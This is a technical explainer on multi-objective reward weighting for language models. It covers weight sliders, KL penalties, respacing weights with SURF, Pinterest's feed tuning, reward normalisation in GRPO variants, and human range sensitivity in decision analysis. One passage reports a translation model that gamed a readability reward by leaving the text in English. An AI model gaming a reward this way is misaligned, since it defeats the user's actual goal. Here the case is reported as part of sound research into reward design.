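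### Choosing among several drafts

In best-of-*N* sampling, the model writes *N* answers and a scorer or the user picks the best. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) train a model to account for this later choice in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*.

In their worked example, an answer is a number *y* between 0 and 1, and its two scores are 1 − *y*² and 1 − (1 − *y*)². The front bulges outward, and weights can reach every point on it, because with weight *w* on the first score the best answer is *y* = 1 − *w*. At equal weights the model always gives *y* = 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both, so a user who draws two answers has nothing to choose between. If each user draws two answers and keeps the one that is better on their preferred score, the best model spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1. The smaller of two such draws has an average square of 1/6, so a user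 who cares about the first score gets 0.83 on average, and by symmetry so does a user who cares about the second. A user who draws only one answer averages 0.67, which is less than the 0.75 they would get if the model always gave 0.5.

The two values of 0.83 come from different picks, and no single answer delivers both. A front made of such values shows what people with different priorities can each get from the same model, rather than a set of reward vectors for one user. Takakura and colleagues prove that each value is a concave function of the model's probabilities, so a mixture of two models achieves at least the average of their values. Every Pareto-optimal combination therefore still has weights that select it.

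In an experiment on Mistral 7B, one reward favoured answers of 50 tokens and another favoured answers of 150. Ordinary training on the average of the two rewards produced answers of around 100 tokens. Training for best-of-*N* produced both short and long answers, and the split grew sharper as *N* increased.

In a second experiment, they trained Alpaca 7B for helpfulness and harmlessness at several weights. They targeted the same KL divergence in every run, which makes the points on a front comparable. The new method did no better than ordinary weighted-sum training with one answer per prompt, but its front lay further out with the best of four answers. Tests with eight answers and with Mistral 7B gave similar results.

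Drafts can also help the third user if that user picks among them. A scorer with equal weights picks paragraph B only if every draft is B, while the third user picks it whenever it appears. The model trained on equal weights with β at 0.1 writes B 16% of the time, so four drafts include it about half the time and eight drafts about three quarters of the time. The reference model writes B a third of the time, which raises those chances to 80% and 96%. This user would therefore do better with four drafts from the reference model than with eight from the weight-trained model.

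## What happens between the ends of a weight slider?

Even when some weight selects the trade-off a user wants, the user still has to find that weight, usually by moving a slider and reading the results. This is easy if small movements make small differences. But on many fronts, nearly all the change happens within a narrow band of the slider's range.

### A slider with three positions

Random mixtures make the achievable set convex, but it can still have flat faces and sharp corners. Lu, Herman and Yu, who proved convexity for stationary policies, also point out that almost every weight selects a corner. Their running example has two states, two actions in each state and a discount factor of one half. Three of its deterministic policies are Pareto-optimal, with values of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) from the first state.

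Let *w* be the weight on the first score. The first two policies tie when

4*w* + 8.5(1 − *w*) = 6.5*w* + 8(1 − *w*),

which gives *w* = 1/6. The second and third tie at *w* = 1/2. A user who moves the slider from 0 to 1 therefore sees one jump at 1/6, another at 1/2, and no change anywhere else.

Suppose the user wants (9.5, 5), halfway between the second and third policies. A weight of 0.499 gives (6.5, 8) and a weight of 0.501 gives (12.5, 2). At exactly 0.5, every point on the edge between them ties, so training could return any of them. (Chebyshev scalarization, which scores a point by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal, can single out points on a flat face.)

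A developer can at least find all the corners in few training runs, using optimistic linear support (OLS). In this example, training at weights of 0 and 1 finds the two outer policies. They tie at a weight of about 0.43, where an undiscovered policy could improve on them most, so the developer trains there next and finds the middle policy. It ties with its neighbours at 1/6 and 1/2. Training at those two weights finds nothing better, so the search stops after five runs. If each run found a true optimum, no corner is missing, and the developer could replace the slider with three buttons, one for each policy.

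### A KL penalty turns the jump into a slope

Suppose a language model can give only the essay A or the single line C, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The closed form for the best policy then replaces the jump at *w* = 0.5 with a logistic curve:

π(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(2*w* − 1)/β)].

When β is 1, the probability of A rises only from 0.27 to 0.73 over the whole slider. When β is 0.1, it rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between *w* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.6 and changes little elsewhere. At *w* = 0.2, it is only 0.002.

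Solving for the weight that gives A a probability *p* shows what the user is up against:

*w* = ½ + (β/2) × log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Going from 10% essays to 90% means moving the slider by about 2.2β, which is 0.22 when β is 0.1 and 0.022 when β is 0.01. When β is 1, a user who wants 90% essays would need a weight of 1.6, which is beyond the slider's range. A β of about a third is a decent compromise here, because the probability of an essay then rises from 5% to 95% across the slider and has already reached 18% at *w* = 0.25. But developers can rarely choose β to suit the slider, because β also determines how far training can move the model from its reference, and its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

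Lu, Herman and Yu propose a similar repair for reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for randomness at every step. They prove that the best achievable value then changes continuously with the weights and that every Pareto-optimal value of the modified problem can still be reached with some choice of weights (Proposition 5). A larger bonus changes the original problem more. On a simulated hopping robot, larger bonuses made training faster and steadier, until the largest of the four they tried lowered the final performance. A continuous slider can still be unpleasant to use. For example, on the logistic curve with β at 0.1, three quarters of the change takes place in a fifth of the slider.

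### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced points

The same trouble arises on smooth fronts with no penalty. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, traced it to the slope of the front. Each weight *w* selects the point where the slope is −*w*/(1 − *w*). The slope barely changes along a long, nearly straight stretch, so a small range of weights has to cover all of it, while a wide range covers only a short section where the front bends sharply.

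Even a quarter circle shows some of this. Eleven weights spaced 0.1 apart give points about 6 degrees apart near the ends and 11 degrees apart in the middle. A less regular front is worse. Suppose an answer with thoroughness *x* can have a brevity of at most 1 − *x*⁴, with *x* between 0 and 1. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

*x* = [*w* / (4(1 − *w*))]^(1/3)

for weights up to 0.8, where *x* reaches 1. The first tenth of the slider takes thoroughness from 0 to 0.30. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 moves the point more than five times as far as going from 0.1 to 0.2, mostly by cutting brevity from 0.51 to 0. The last fifth of the slider does nothing.

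A developer can try to fill the widest gap between neighbouring points by training again at a weight in between. Adaptive weighted-sum methods build on this idea. It works on a curved front, but on a flat face, training at any new weight produces one of the two corners, so the gap stays open unless the developer adds a constraint that excludes them.

### Respacing the weights

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, work out the whole correction at once. They begin with the traversal speed *v*(*w*), the distance the optimal point moves per unit of weight. Adding up the speed from 0 to *w* gives the arc length *s*(*w*), the distance travelled along the front so far. Dividing by the total length gives

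Φ(*w*) = *s*(*w*)/*s*(1),

the fraction of the front that the slider has covered by weight *w*. To get points at equal distances, the developer runs this function backwards. For *N* + 1 points, the weights are Φ⁻¹(0), Φ⁻¹(1/*N*), Φ⁻¹(2/*N*) and so on up to Φ⁻¹(1). The table does this for A and C with β at 0.1, measuring distance in average scores.

| Evenly spaced weight | Chance of A | Respaced weight | Chance of A |
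|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 0 | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.431 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 0.480 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 0.520 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 99.8% | 0.569 | 80% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 1 | over 99.9% |

A user could also ask for a position directly, such as 30% of the way along the front, and the system would look up Φ⁻¹(0.3). The slider would then show a position on the front rather than an exchange rate between the two scores, and that is probably closer to what most people expect. Distances along the front would still depend on the units of the scores.

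Jiang and colleagues derive the speed exactly for problems with a single state, such as a language model answering one prompt under a KL penalty. If distance is measured in scores with the penalty subtracted, then

*v*(*w*) = √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²) × Var(*r*₁ − *r*₂) / β,

where Var(*r*₁ − *r*₂) is the variance of the difference between an answer's two scores, over answers drawn at that weight. The slider moves the point quickly while the model is still undecided between very different answers, and slowly once it has settled on one kind. When the rewards are unknown, the developer can estimate them from samples and insert the estimates. The error in Φ then falls with the square root of the number of samples, as it also did in Jiang and colleagues' simulations.

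Most problems have no such formula, so the general algorithm alternates between training and respacing the weights. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a model briefly at each one and measures the distances between neighbouring points. It adds up these distances and interpolates to estimate Φ, then blends this estimate with the previous one to choose new weights. Each model then continues training from where it stopped.

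### When the correction works

The convergence proof covers two objectives and rests on three assumptions:

- **Hidden convexity.** Some one-to-one change of variables makes every objective strongly convex when written as a cost. Each weight then has exactly one optimum, and every Pareto-optimal point has a weight. Occupancy measures do this for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if the agent visits every state often enough.
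- **Stable constraints.** The same constraints bind at every weight, and none of them is redundant.
- **A real trade-off everywhere.** At no weight do the two objectives change identically in every direction the constraints allow.

Together, these conditions keep the speed between a positive minimum and a finite maximum, which rules out true dead zones and true jumps. A front with flat faces has both, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

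The theorem allows near-dead zones, but they weaken its guarantee. In the example with A and C and β = 0.1, the speed is about 3,900 times higher in the middle of the slider than at its ends. The number of segments the theorem requires grows at least as the 1.5th power of this ratio, so five or ten segments are far too few. The guaranteed progress is also slow. With the blending rate of 0.3 that Jiang and colleagues used, the bound on the error shrinks by 7.5% per round, down to a floor proportional to 1/*N*². The method may do better in practice. In a toy problem where Jiang and colleagues varied the ratio of speeds up to about ten, the error of the first estimate grew with the unevenness, but the final error hardly depended on it.

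They tested the method on three control tasks and one language model. The table gives the gap ratio, which is the longest distance between neighbouring points divided by the shortest, so 1 means the points are evenly spaced. UMOD is a competing method that fits a model of the front and uses it to pick new preferences whose predicted points are far apart.

| Task | Points | Even weights | OLS | UMOD | SURF |
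|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 16 | 17.2 | 26.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Fishing or gathering wood | 11 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Mountain car | 6 | 75.0 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Reddit summaries | 6 | 5.9 | – | – | 2.9 |

This version of Deep Sea Treasure has a KL penalty, so the submarine moves partly at random and weighted sums can reach intermediate trade-offs. With evenly spaced weights, many of the policies followed nearly identical routes. Respacing the weights more than doubled the hypervolume on this task, but improved only the spacing on the fishing task. OLS spaced the submarine policies poorly, which is unsurprising because it is designed to find corners. Rewarded soups had an almost perfect gap ratio of 1.04 on the submarine task, but its evenly spaced policies were well short of the front. The mountain car figures vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of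 3.75 for SURF and 97 for even weights.

In the language model experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the post. Both methods had the same training budget per weight. SURF kept the two end points and moved the four weights in between. The standard deviation of its gap ratio, 5.35, is larger than the ratio, because each measurement used only 64 prompts and one unusually short gap can inflate the ratio. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. These spreads come from repeated evaluation and don't show how much the results would differ in a second training run.

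### A weight sweep at Pinterest

The image-sharing service Pinterest uses a weight sweep to tune its home feed. A ranking model predicts how users will respond to each post, or Pin, and the feed orders Pins by a weighted sum of the predictions. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that chooses two of those weights for each request, from 49 possible combinations. For each combination, it predicts the chance that the user saves a Pin and the chance that they view one among related Pins, then picks the combination with the highest weighted sum of the two chances. The weight in this last sum acts as the slider, and staff can change it without retraining.

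Zhou and colleagues tried 25 slider settings on logged data. The feed had used a random combination for 1.25% of requests, so they could estimate each setting's results from the requests where the random combination matched the one that setting would have used. They discarded the dominated settings and tested three of the rest on live traffic for two weeks.

| Weight on related-Pin views | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related-Pin views, predicted | Related-Pin views, live |
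|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

All three settings lie within 0.07 of each other on a slider that runs from 0 to 1. Someone who tried only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would have missed most of the useful choices. The sweep ranked the settings correctly but predicted amounts less reliably, and at 0.21 it predicted a gain in related-Pin views that didn't appear. Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between predicted and live results, but each is based on three points.

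The useful range also differed between groups of users. For casual users, 0.18 favoured related-Pin views most among the three settings tested, while for the least active group, 0.17 favoured saves most. A setting that works as a compromise for one group can therefore be close to an extreme for another.

### Smooth on average, abrupt on one prompt

For each request, Pinterest's second model picks the best of 49 combinations, so as the slider moves, its choice stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly. These changes happen at different settings for different requests, so the averages shift gradually, as they do when a language model switches to essays on one prompt after another.

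Suppose that on some prompt the essay gains *g* in thoroughness over the single line and loses *l* in brevity. The two tie at the threshold *w*\* = *l*/(*g* + *l*). From a reference model that gives each half the probability, a KL-penalised model writes the essay with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−(*g* + *l*)(*w* − *w*\*)/β)].

The larger the difference between the two answers, the more abrupt the switch. If many prompts have *g* + *l* = 2 and thresholds spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and β is 0.1, moving the slider from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the overall share of essays from 50% to 67%, and the slider appears to give smooth control across its range. But a user whose prompt has a threshold of 0.7 gets an essay 2% of the time at 0.5, 12% at 0.6 and 88% at 0.8. Respacing the weights with SURF wouldn't help this user if the developer computed Φ from averages over prompts, as Jiang and colleagues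 did.

The best answer to a single prompt can lengthen gradually as the weight rises, rather than jump, if the model can write answers of many lengths and their scores form a front that bulges outwards. Developers can check each prompt separately, because the closed form implies that the average of thoroughness minus brevity should rise by Var(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β per unit of weight. They can sample some answers to one prompt at the current setting and compute the variance. If it is close to zero, the slider is in a dead zone for that prompt. If the variance is large but the scores still don't move when the weight changes, the training is at fault. One model in Karouzos and Aletras's experiment took its weights from the prompt, and its helpfulness barely changed across eleven settings, so it would be a good candidate for this test.

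## What does a weight mean when reward scores have different scales?

To interpret the exchange rate that a weight vector sets, we need to know what one point of each score is worth. In the running example, the scores range from 0 to 1, but most reward models produce scores on an arbitrary scale.

### What one point of reward is worth

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons, in which a labeller sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that *y*₁ beats *y*₂ is

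P = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)))].

The gap between the scores is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. Labellers pick the first answer 73% of the time when it scores one point higher and 88% of the time when it scores two points higher.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives this formula by assuming that judgements are noisy and that the noise has a scale of exactly one, so one point of reward equals the scale of the labelling noise. Length is easy to see, so labellers might agree 95% of the time on which of two answers is briefer, but only 70% of the time on which is more thorough. The reward gap between the two answers would then be 2.9 points for brevity and 0.8 for thoroughness, even if labellers cared about both equally. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that comparisons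 alone can't separate how good an answer is from how closely the labellers looked.

Training also affects the gaps between reward scores. If labellers always prefer one answer of a pair, the fit keeps improving as the gap widens, so the final gap depends on when training stops. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that pairs with similar internal representations get weak updates even when the model ranks them wrongly.

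Equal gaps in reward score also may not matter equally to a reader. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares an answer that beats a reference answer 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice the difference, but the two scores are 2.3 points apart, as far apart as the scores of answers that beat the reference 50% and 91% of the time.

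The scores have no fixed zero either, because adding a constant to every answer's score on a prompt leaves the gaps unchanged. This doesn't change which answer a weighted sum selects, since every total rises equally, but it can change the choice of the third user, who judges by the lower of the two scores. If every thoroughness score rises by 1, the essay A scores (2, 0), the paragraph B (1.4, 0.4) and the single line C (1, 1), and this user's rule now selects C instead of B. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met the same problem when taking the median or minimum of several reward models' scores. They addressed it by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

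### Nominal and effective weights

Let *s*ᵢ be the spread (standard deviation) of score *i* over some set of answers. One typical difference in that score changes the weighted sum by *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, so the effective weight is

*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ*w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ.

If thoroughness scores have a spread of 4 and brevity scores a spread of 1, weights of (0.5, 0.5) on the raw scores act like weights of (0.8, 0.2) on standardised scores, which all have a spread of 1. To give the two qualities equal influence, the user would have to set the raw weights to 0.2 for thoroughness and 0.8 for brevity.

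Examiners have long had this problem. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) describes a test with 100 one-point multiple-choice questions and four written questions worth ten points each. The examiner wants multiple choice to make up 60% of a 150-point scale. The multiple-choice and written weights are 0.9 and 1.5 if they apply to total scores, but 90 and 6 if they apply to average scores per question. Both pairs give every student the same mark.

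Brennan defines "effective weight" differently, as a component's share of the variance. By that definition, multiple choice accounts for 58% of the variance in students' underlying scores but only 32% of the variance from measurement error. The two definitions can give very different numbers. If thoroughness and brevity are uncorrelated, effective weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the sense used here correspond to variance shares of 94% and 6%.

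### Rescaling and reshaping

Multiplying a score by a positive number *a* and dividing its weight by *a* leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Rescaling therefore changes the weight needed to reach a point, but not whether any weight can reach it. If thoroughness scores are four times as large, A scores (4, 0), B (1.6, 0.4) and C (0, 1). A and C then tie at a thoroughness weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5. Both total 0.8 at that weight, and B still loses with 0.64.

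A nonlinear transformation can change the outcome. Taking the square root of every score preserves the order of the answers on each quality, but B becomes (0.63, 0.63) while A and C stay the same, so equal weights now select B. Squaring the scores would move B deeper into the dent. In an example with learned rewards from Wang and colleagues, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their summed log-odds are equal. Under a concave transformation that flattens high scores, the balanced answer's probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 1.8.

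The total of the weights matters as well when training includes a KL penalty. For any positive constant *c*,

*c* × Σ*w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − β × KL = *c* × [Σ*w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − (β/*c*) × KL].

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying every weight by *c* is the same as dividing β by *c*. Changing the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) with β at 0.1 has the same effect as halving β, and lowers the probability of B from 16% to 6%. A developer who rescales the rewards and then renormalises the weights also has to adjust β to keep the same policy. In the example with the larger thoroughness scores, weights of (0.2, 0.8) with β at 0.16 reproduce the original policy for (0.5, 0.5) with β at 0.1.

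### Standardising, min–max scaling and ranking

Developers can put scores on a common scale in several ways:

- **Standardising** subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The weights then compare typical differences.
- **Min–max scaling** maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. The weights then compare the full distance from worst to best, which is easy to explain to a user, but a single extreme answer can change it. If one endless answer stretches the brevity range from 1 point to 10, a point of brevity loses nine tenths of its value.
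- **Ranking** keeps only the order, so it is nonlinear. Ranked from worst to best on each quality, A, B and C score (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), and all three tie at equal weights. Adding the rambling paragraph D changes the rank totals to 5 for A, 6 for B, 5 for C and 4 for D. B now wins because of an answer that nobody wants.

The developer must also decide which answers to compute the scale from.

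| Scale computed over | What the weights compare under standardising | What changes the exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed dataset | Typical differences across all its answers | A new dataset or reward model |
| Each training batch | Typical differences among the model's current answers | Learning, and the mix of prompts in the batch |
| Each prompt | Typical differences among answers to that prompt | Every new prompt |

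Measuring spread on a fixed dataset gives weights the most stable meaning for the user, but the arbitrary constants in Bradley–Terry scores can distort it. Suppose both scores have a spread of 1 within each prompt, but the thoroughness scorer also adds a different constant to each prompt's scores, and these constants have a spread of 3. The overall spread of thoroughness is √10, or about 3.2. After standardising, equal weights give thoroughness an effective weight of only 0.24 instead of 0.5 on any one prompt. The developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's mean before measuring the spread. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that standardising within a prompt also cancels these constants.

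Batch statistics drift during training. If the model learns to be brief and the spread of brevity falls from 1 to 0.25, each point of brevity counts four times as much, although the user hasn't moved the slider. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids the drift by measuring means and spreads once, on a large sample of answers from the starting model, and keeping them fixed.

Standardising rewards within each prompt changes the slider most. Suppose the model can write only an essay or a single line. On one prompt, the essay scores 0.9 higher on thoroughness and 0.1 lower on brevity, so it becomes the better choice when the weight on thoroughness exceeds 0.1. On another, it scores 0.1 higher on thoroughness and 0.9 lower on brevity, so the switch comes at 0.9. Standardising within each prompt makes the two differences equal in size, so both switches move to 0.5. The average across prompts then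 jumps at 0.5 instead of changing gradually.

Average scores can also get worse. At equal weights, with a KL penalty and a reference model that gives both answers the same probability, the model would write the essay half the time on each prompt. Always writing it on the first prompt and never on the second would give higher average thoroughness and higher average brevity. This comparison assumes that a point means the same on both prompts. If it doesn't, averaging the raw scores makes little sense.

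A small spread within a prompt may also be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by it amplifies errors in the training updates.

### Normalising each reward before adding

In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm computes each answer's total reward, subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the spread of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability. Because the algorithm sums the rewards before dividing, a reward with a large spread dominates the advantage.

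*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly the reward with the larger spread dominates the advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with spreads of 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. In one experiment, a model trained to translate English into readable Japanese learned to leave the text in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. The paper's method standardises each reward within the group before adding them, so that both uncorrelated rewards have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the Llama model trained this way produced the better translation 69% of the time against the original model, compared with 36% after ordinary GRPO.

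*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, uses the same idea with two additions. It multiplies each standardised reward by its weight before summing, and it standardises the sums again across the whole batch, which keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards.

The GDPO paper mainly argues that GRPO discards information. When two answers are scored on two rewards of 0 or 1 and one answer earns neither, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. The paper also claims that GDPO improves on GRPO when three answers each have rewards totalling 1, with (1, 1, 0) for the first quality and (0, 0, 1) for the second. But the two sets of standardised rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel at equal weights and GDPO learns nothing from this group either.

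*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that separate normalisation can distinguish answers with equal weighted totals, which GRPO can't. It is debatable whether a method should distinguish them. If a user's utility is that weighted sum, such answers are equally good, and a method that favours one of them is using a different exchange rate between the rewards.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on calling external tools in the correct format, on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and on programming with rewards for passing tests, staying within the limit and avoiding bugs. The table shows some of the results.

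| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Format or length rule broken, GRPO | Format or length rule broken, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
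| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 65.6% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 15.8% |

Liu and colleagues' test of the weights matters more for a slider. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. On AIME, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness.

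Standardising may add to the effect in GDPO. If half of 16 answers break the limit, the standardised scores for obeying and breaking it differ by about 1.9, but if only one does, they differ by 4. The penalty for breaking the limit therefore grows as the model learns to obey it.

The weight controlled the trade-off better when Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers. Lowering the weight then steadily increased the share of overlong answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Giving the length reward only for correct answers multiplies it by the correctness reward, which replaces the weighted sum with a different utility function.

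Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO:

- Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of a programming model. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other on average up to 3 billion parameters, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion. The paper's own method, which changes only the common divisor and so keeps the chosen exchange rate, beat both at every size.
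- Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, measured accuracy on new tool-calling prompts. With two rewards GRPO scored 0.479 and GDPO 0.474. With three GDPO led by 0.446 to 0.397, and with four they were almost level.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that four variants of GDPO failed to beat a method that grants secondary rewards only for correct answers. One of the four crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the principle.

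GDPO thus seems useful when one reward would otherwise dominate another, but it doesn't make a user's weights easier to interpret. With ordinary GRPO, a small reward can determine the whole advantage when no other reward varies within the group. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received a small extra reward at each step. Varying its coefficient tenfold had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

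### Two scores for one quality

Suppose a developer adds a third score, for detail, that turns out to be identical to the thoroughness score. A user who gives each of the three scores a weight of one third is then giving thoroughness a total weight of two thirds, and will get the essay.

Partial overlap has a milder effect. For standardised scores, the covariance between the weighted sum and score *k* is

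*w*ₖ + Σ*w*ⱼρⱼₖ,

where the sum runs over the other scores and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between scores *j* and *k*. Under a strong KL penalty, training changes the average of score *k* by roughly this amount divided by β. If detail and thoroughness have a correlation of 0.8 and neither correlates with brevity, the value is 0.6 for each of them and 0.33 for brevity. Negative correlations matter too. With weights of 0.7 for thoroughness and 0.3 for brevity and a correlation of −0.8, the value for brevity is −0.26, so training makes answers longer despite the positive weight on brevity.

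Olaleye and colleagues try to correct for overlap by transforming the standardised rewards into uncorrelated ones before applying the weights. This can backfire. For two rewards with weights *a* > *b*, the correction penalises the second reward whenever the correlation exceeds

2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²),

which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics experiment, the rewards for accuracy and format had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. On tool calling with three rewards, the correction came with a 3.8% higher training reward than GDPO, but accuracy on new prompts didn't improve.

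Whether to correct for correlation between scores depends on what the weights are for. If the user values thoroughness and detail separately, both should count, even if they usually rise together. If the two scorers measure the same thing, the developer should merge them, as Olaleye and colleagues recommend for near-duplicates. No formula can distinguish these cases from the scores alone. Carlson (2014) shows in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* that a component's unique contribution to the variance of a total is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated.

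### Choosing weights before seeing the options

A weight chosen in advance has to both express importance and compensate for the scale of the scores. Even a user who understands the units may lack the information to choose one. If their utility function is smooth and the front is convex, the weights that select their favourite point are proportional to the slopes of the utility function at that point. So they would need to know roughly where that point is before they could state the weights.

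Suppose a user's utility is thoroughness times brevity. If the front is a quarter circle with radius one, their favourite point is (0.71, 0.71), and equal weights select it. If the model can score twice as high on brevity, the front becomes a quarter ellipse and the favourite point moves to (0.71, 1.41). There, utility rises at a rate of 1.41 with thoroughness and 0.71 with brevity, so the user has to set the weight on thoroughness to 0.67, even though their preferences haven't changed. Keeping the weight at 0.5 would give them about (0.45, 1.79), with a fifth less utility.

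## Can people state their own weights?

A user who knows the options still has to turn a preference into numbers. Decision analysts, who help people make hard choices by breaking them into parts, have studied this step since the 1970s. Their experiments mostly concern jobs, cars and public projects, but the task was much like setting a row of sliders. Participants made some of the same mistakes in study after study.

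### A weight belongs to a range

People can't give a definite answer to "How important is brevity?" without knowing how much brevity is at stake. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary. This person still wouldn't take an otherwise worse job that pays ten Finnish marks more, because such a small difference hardly matters to them.

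Decision analysts deal with this by tying each weight to a range. In their additive value model, the value of an option *x* is

*v*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ),

where *v*ᵢ is 0 at the worst level of quality *i* under consideration and 1 at the best. Moving quality *i* from its worst level to its best raises the total by exactly *w*ᵢ. The weight is therefore the value of that whole step, and it has to shrink when the step does.

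Suppose thoroughness is the number of relevant facts in an answer, from zero to ten, and brevity depends on its length, from 1,000 words at worst to 100 at best. A user values going from worst to best at 100 points for thoroughness and 60 for brevity, so the weights are 100/160 = 0.625 and 60/160 = 0.375. If every fact counts equally and so does every word, one more fact is worth 10 points and saving 90 words is worth 6. This user would therefore accept up to 150 extra words for one more fact.

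On the next prompt, the model can give all ten facts in 300 words or seven of them in 210. Suppose the system rescales brevity so that 300 words scores 0 and 210 words scores 1. Moving from 0 to 1 on brevity is now worth only 6 points, so the weights should become 0.94 and 0.06. The longer answer then wins by 0.94 to 0.72. But if the user keeps the old weights, the shorter answer wins by 0.81 to 0.63, and the user loses three facts worth 30 points to save 90 words worth 6 points.

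### People adjust too little

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, varied the attribute ranges to test whether people change their weights as the theory requires. They measured the weights in two ways, by asking directly for ratios of importance and by inferring the weights by regression. People adjusted too little under both methods, but the regression weights were closer to what the theory requires.

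Von Nitzsch and Weber also devised an index of range sensitivity, which is 0 when people don't change their weights and 1 when they adjust them fully. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists the values from several studies. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking in two experiments. The index was 0.12 for direct questions about importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions.

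These numbers are large enough to change the answer a user gets. In the example, the ratio of the brevity weight to the thoroughness weight should fall from 0.6 to 0.06. If the index is the share of that fall that the user makes, an index of 0.34 lowers the ratio only to 0.42, and the shorter answer still wins. The user needs an index above 0.56 to get the longer one. Other cases need a higher index. Monat describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 when choosing between three cars whose prices differ by at most $200. Even with an index of 0.62, the cheapest car narrowly wins, although it is the worst or joint worst on fuel economy, performance and style.

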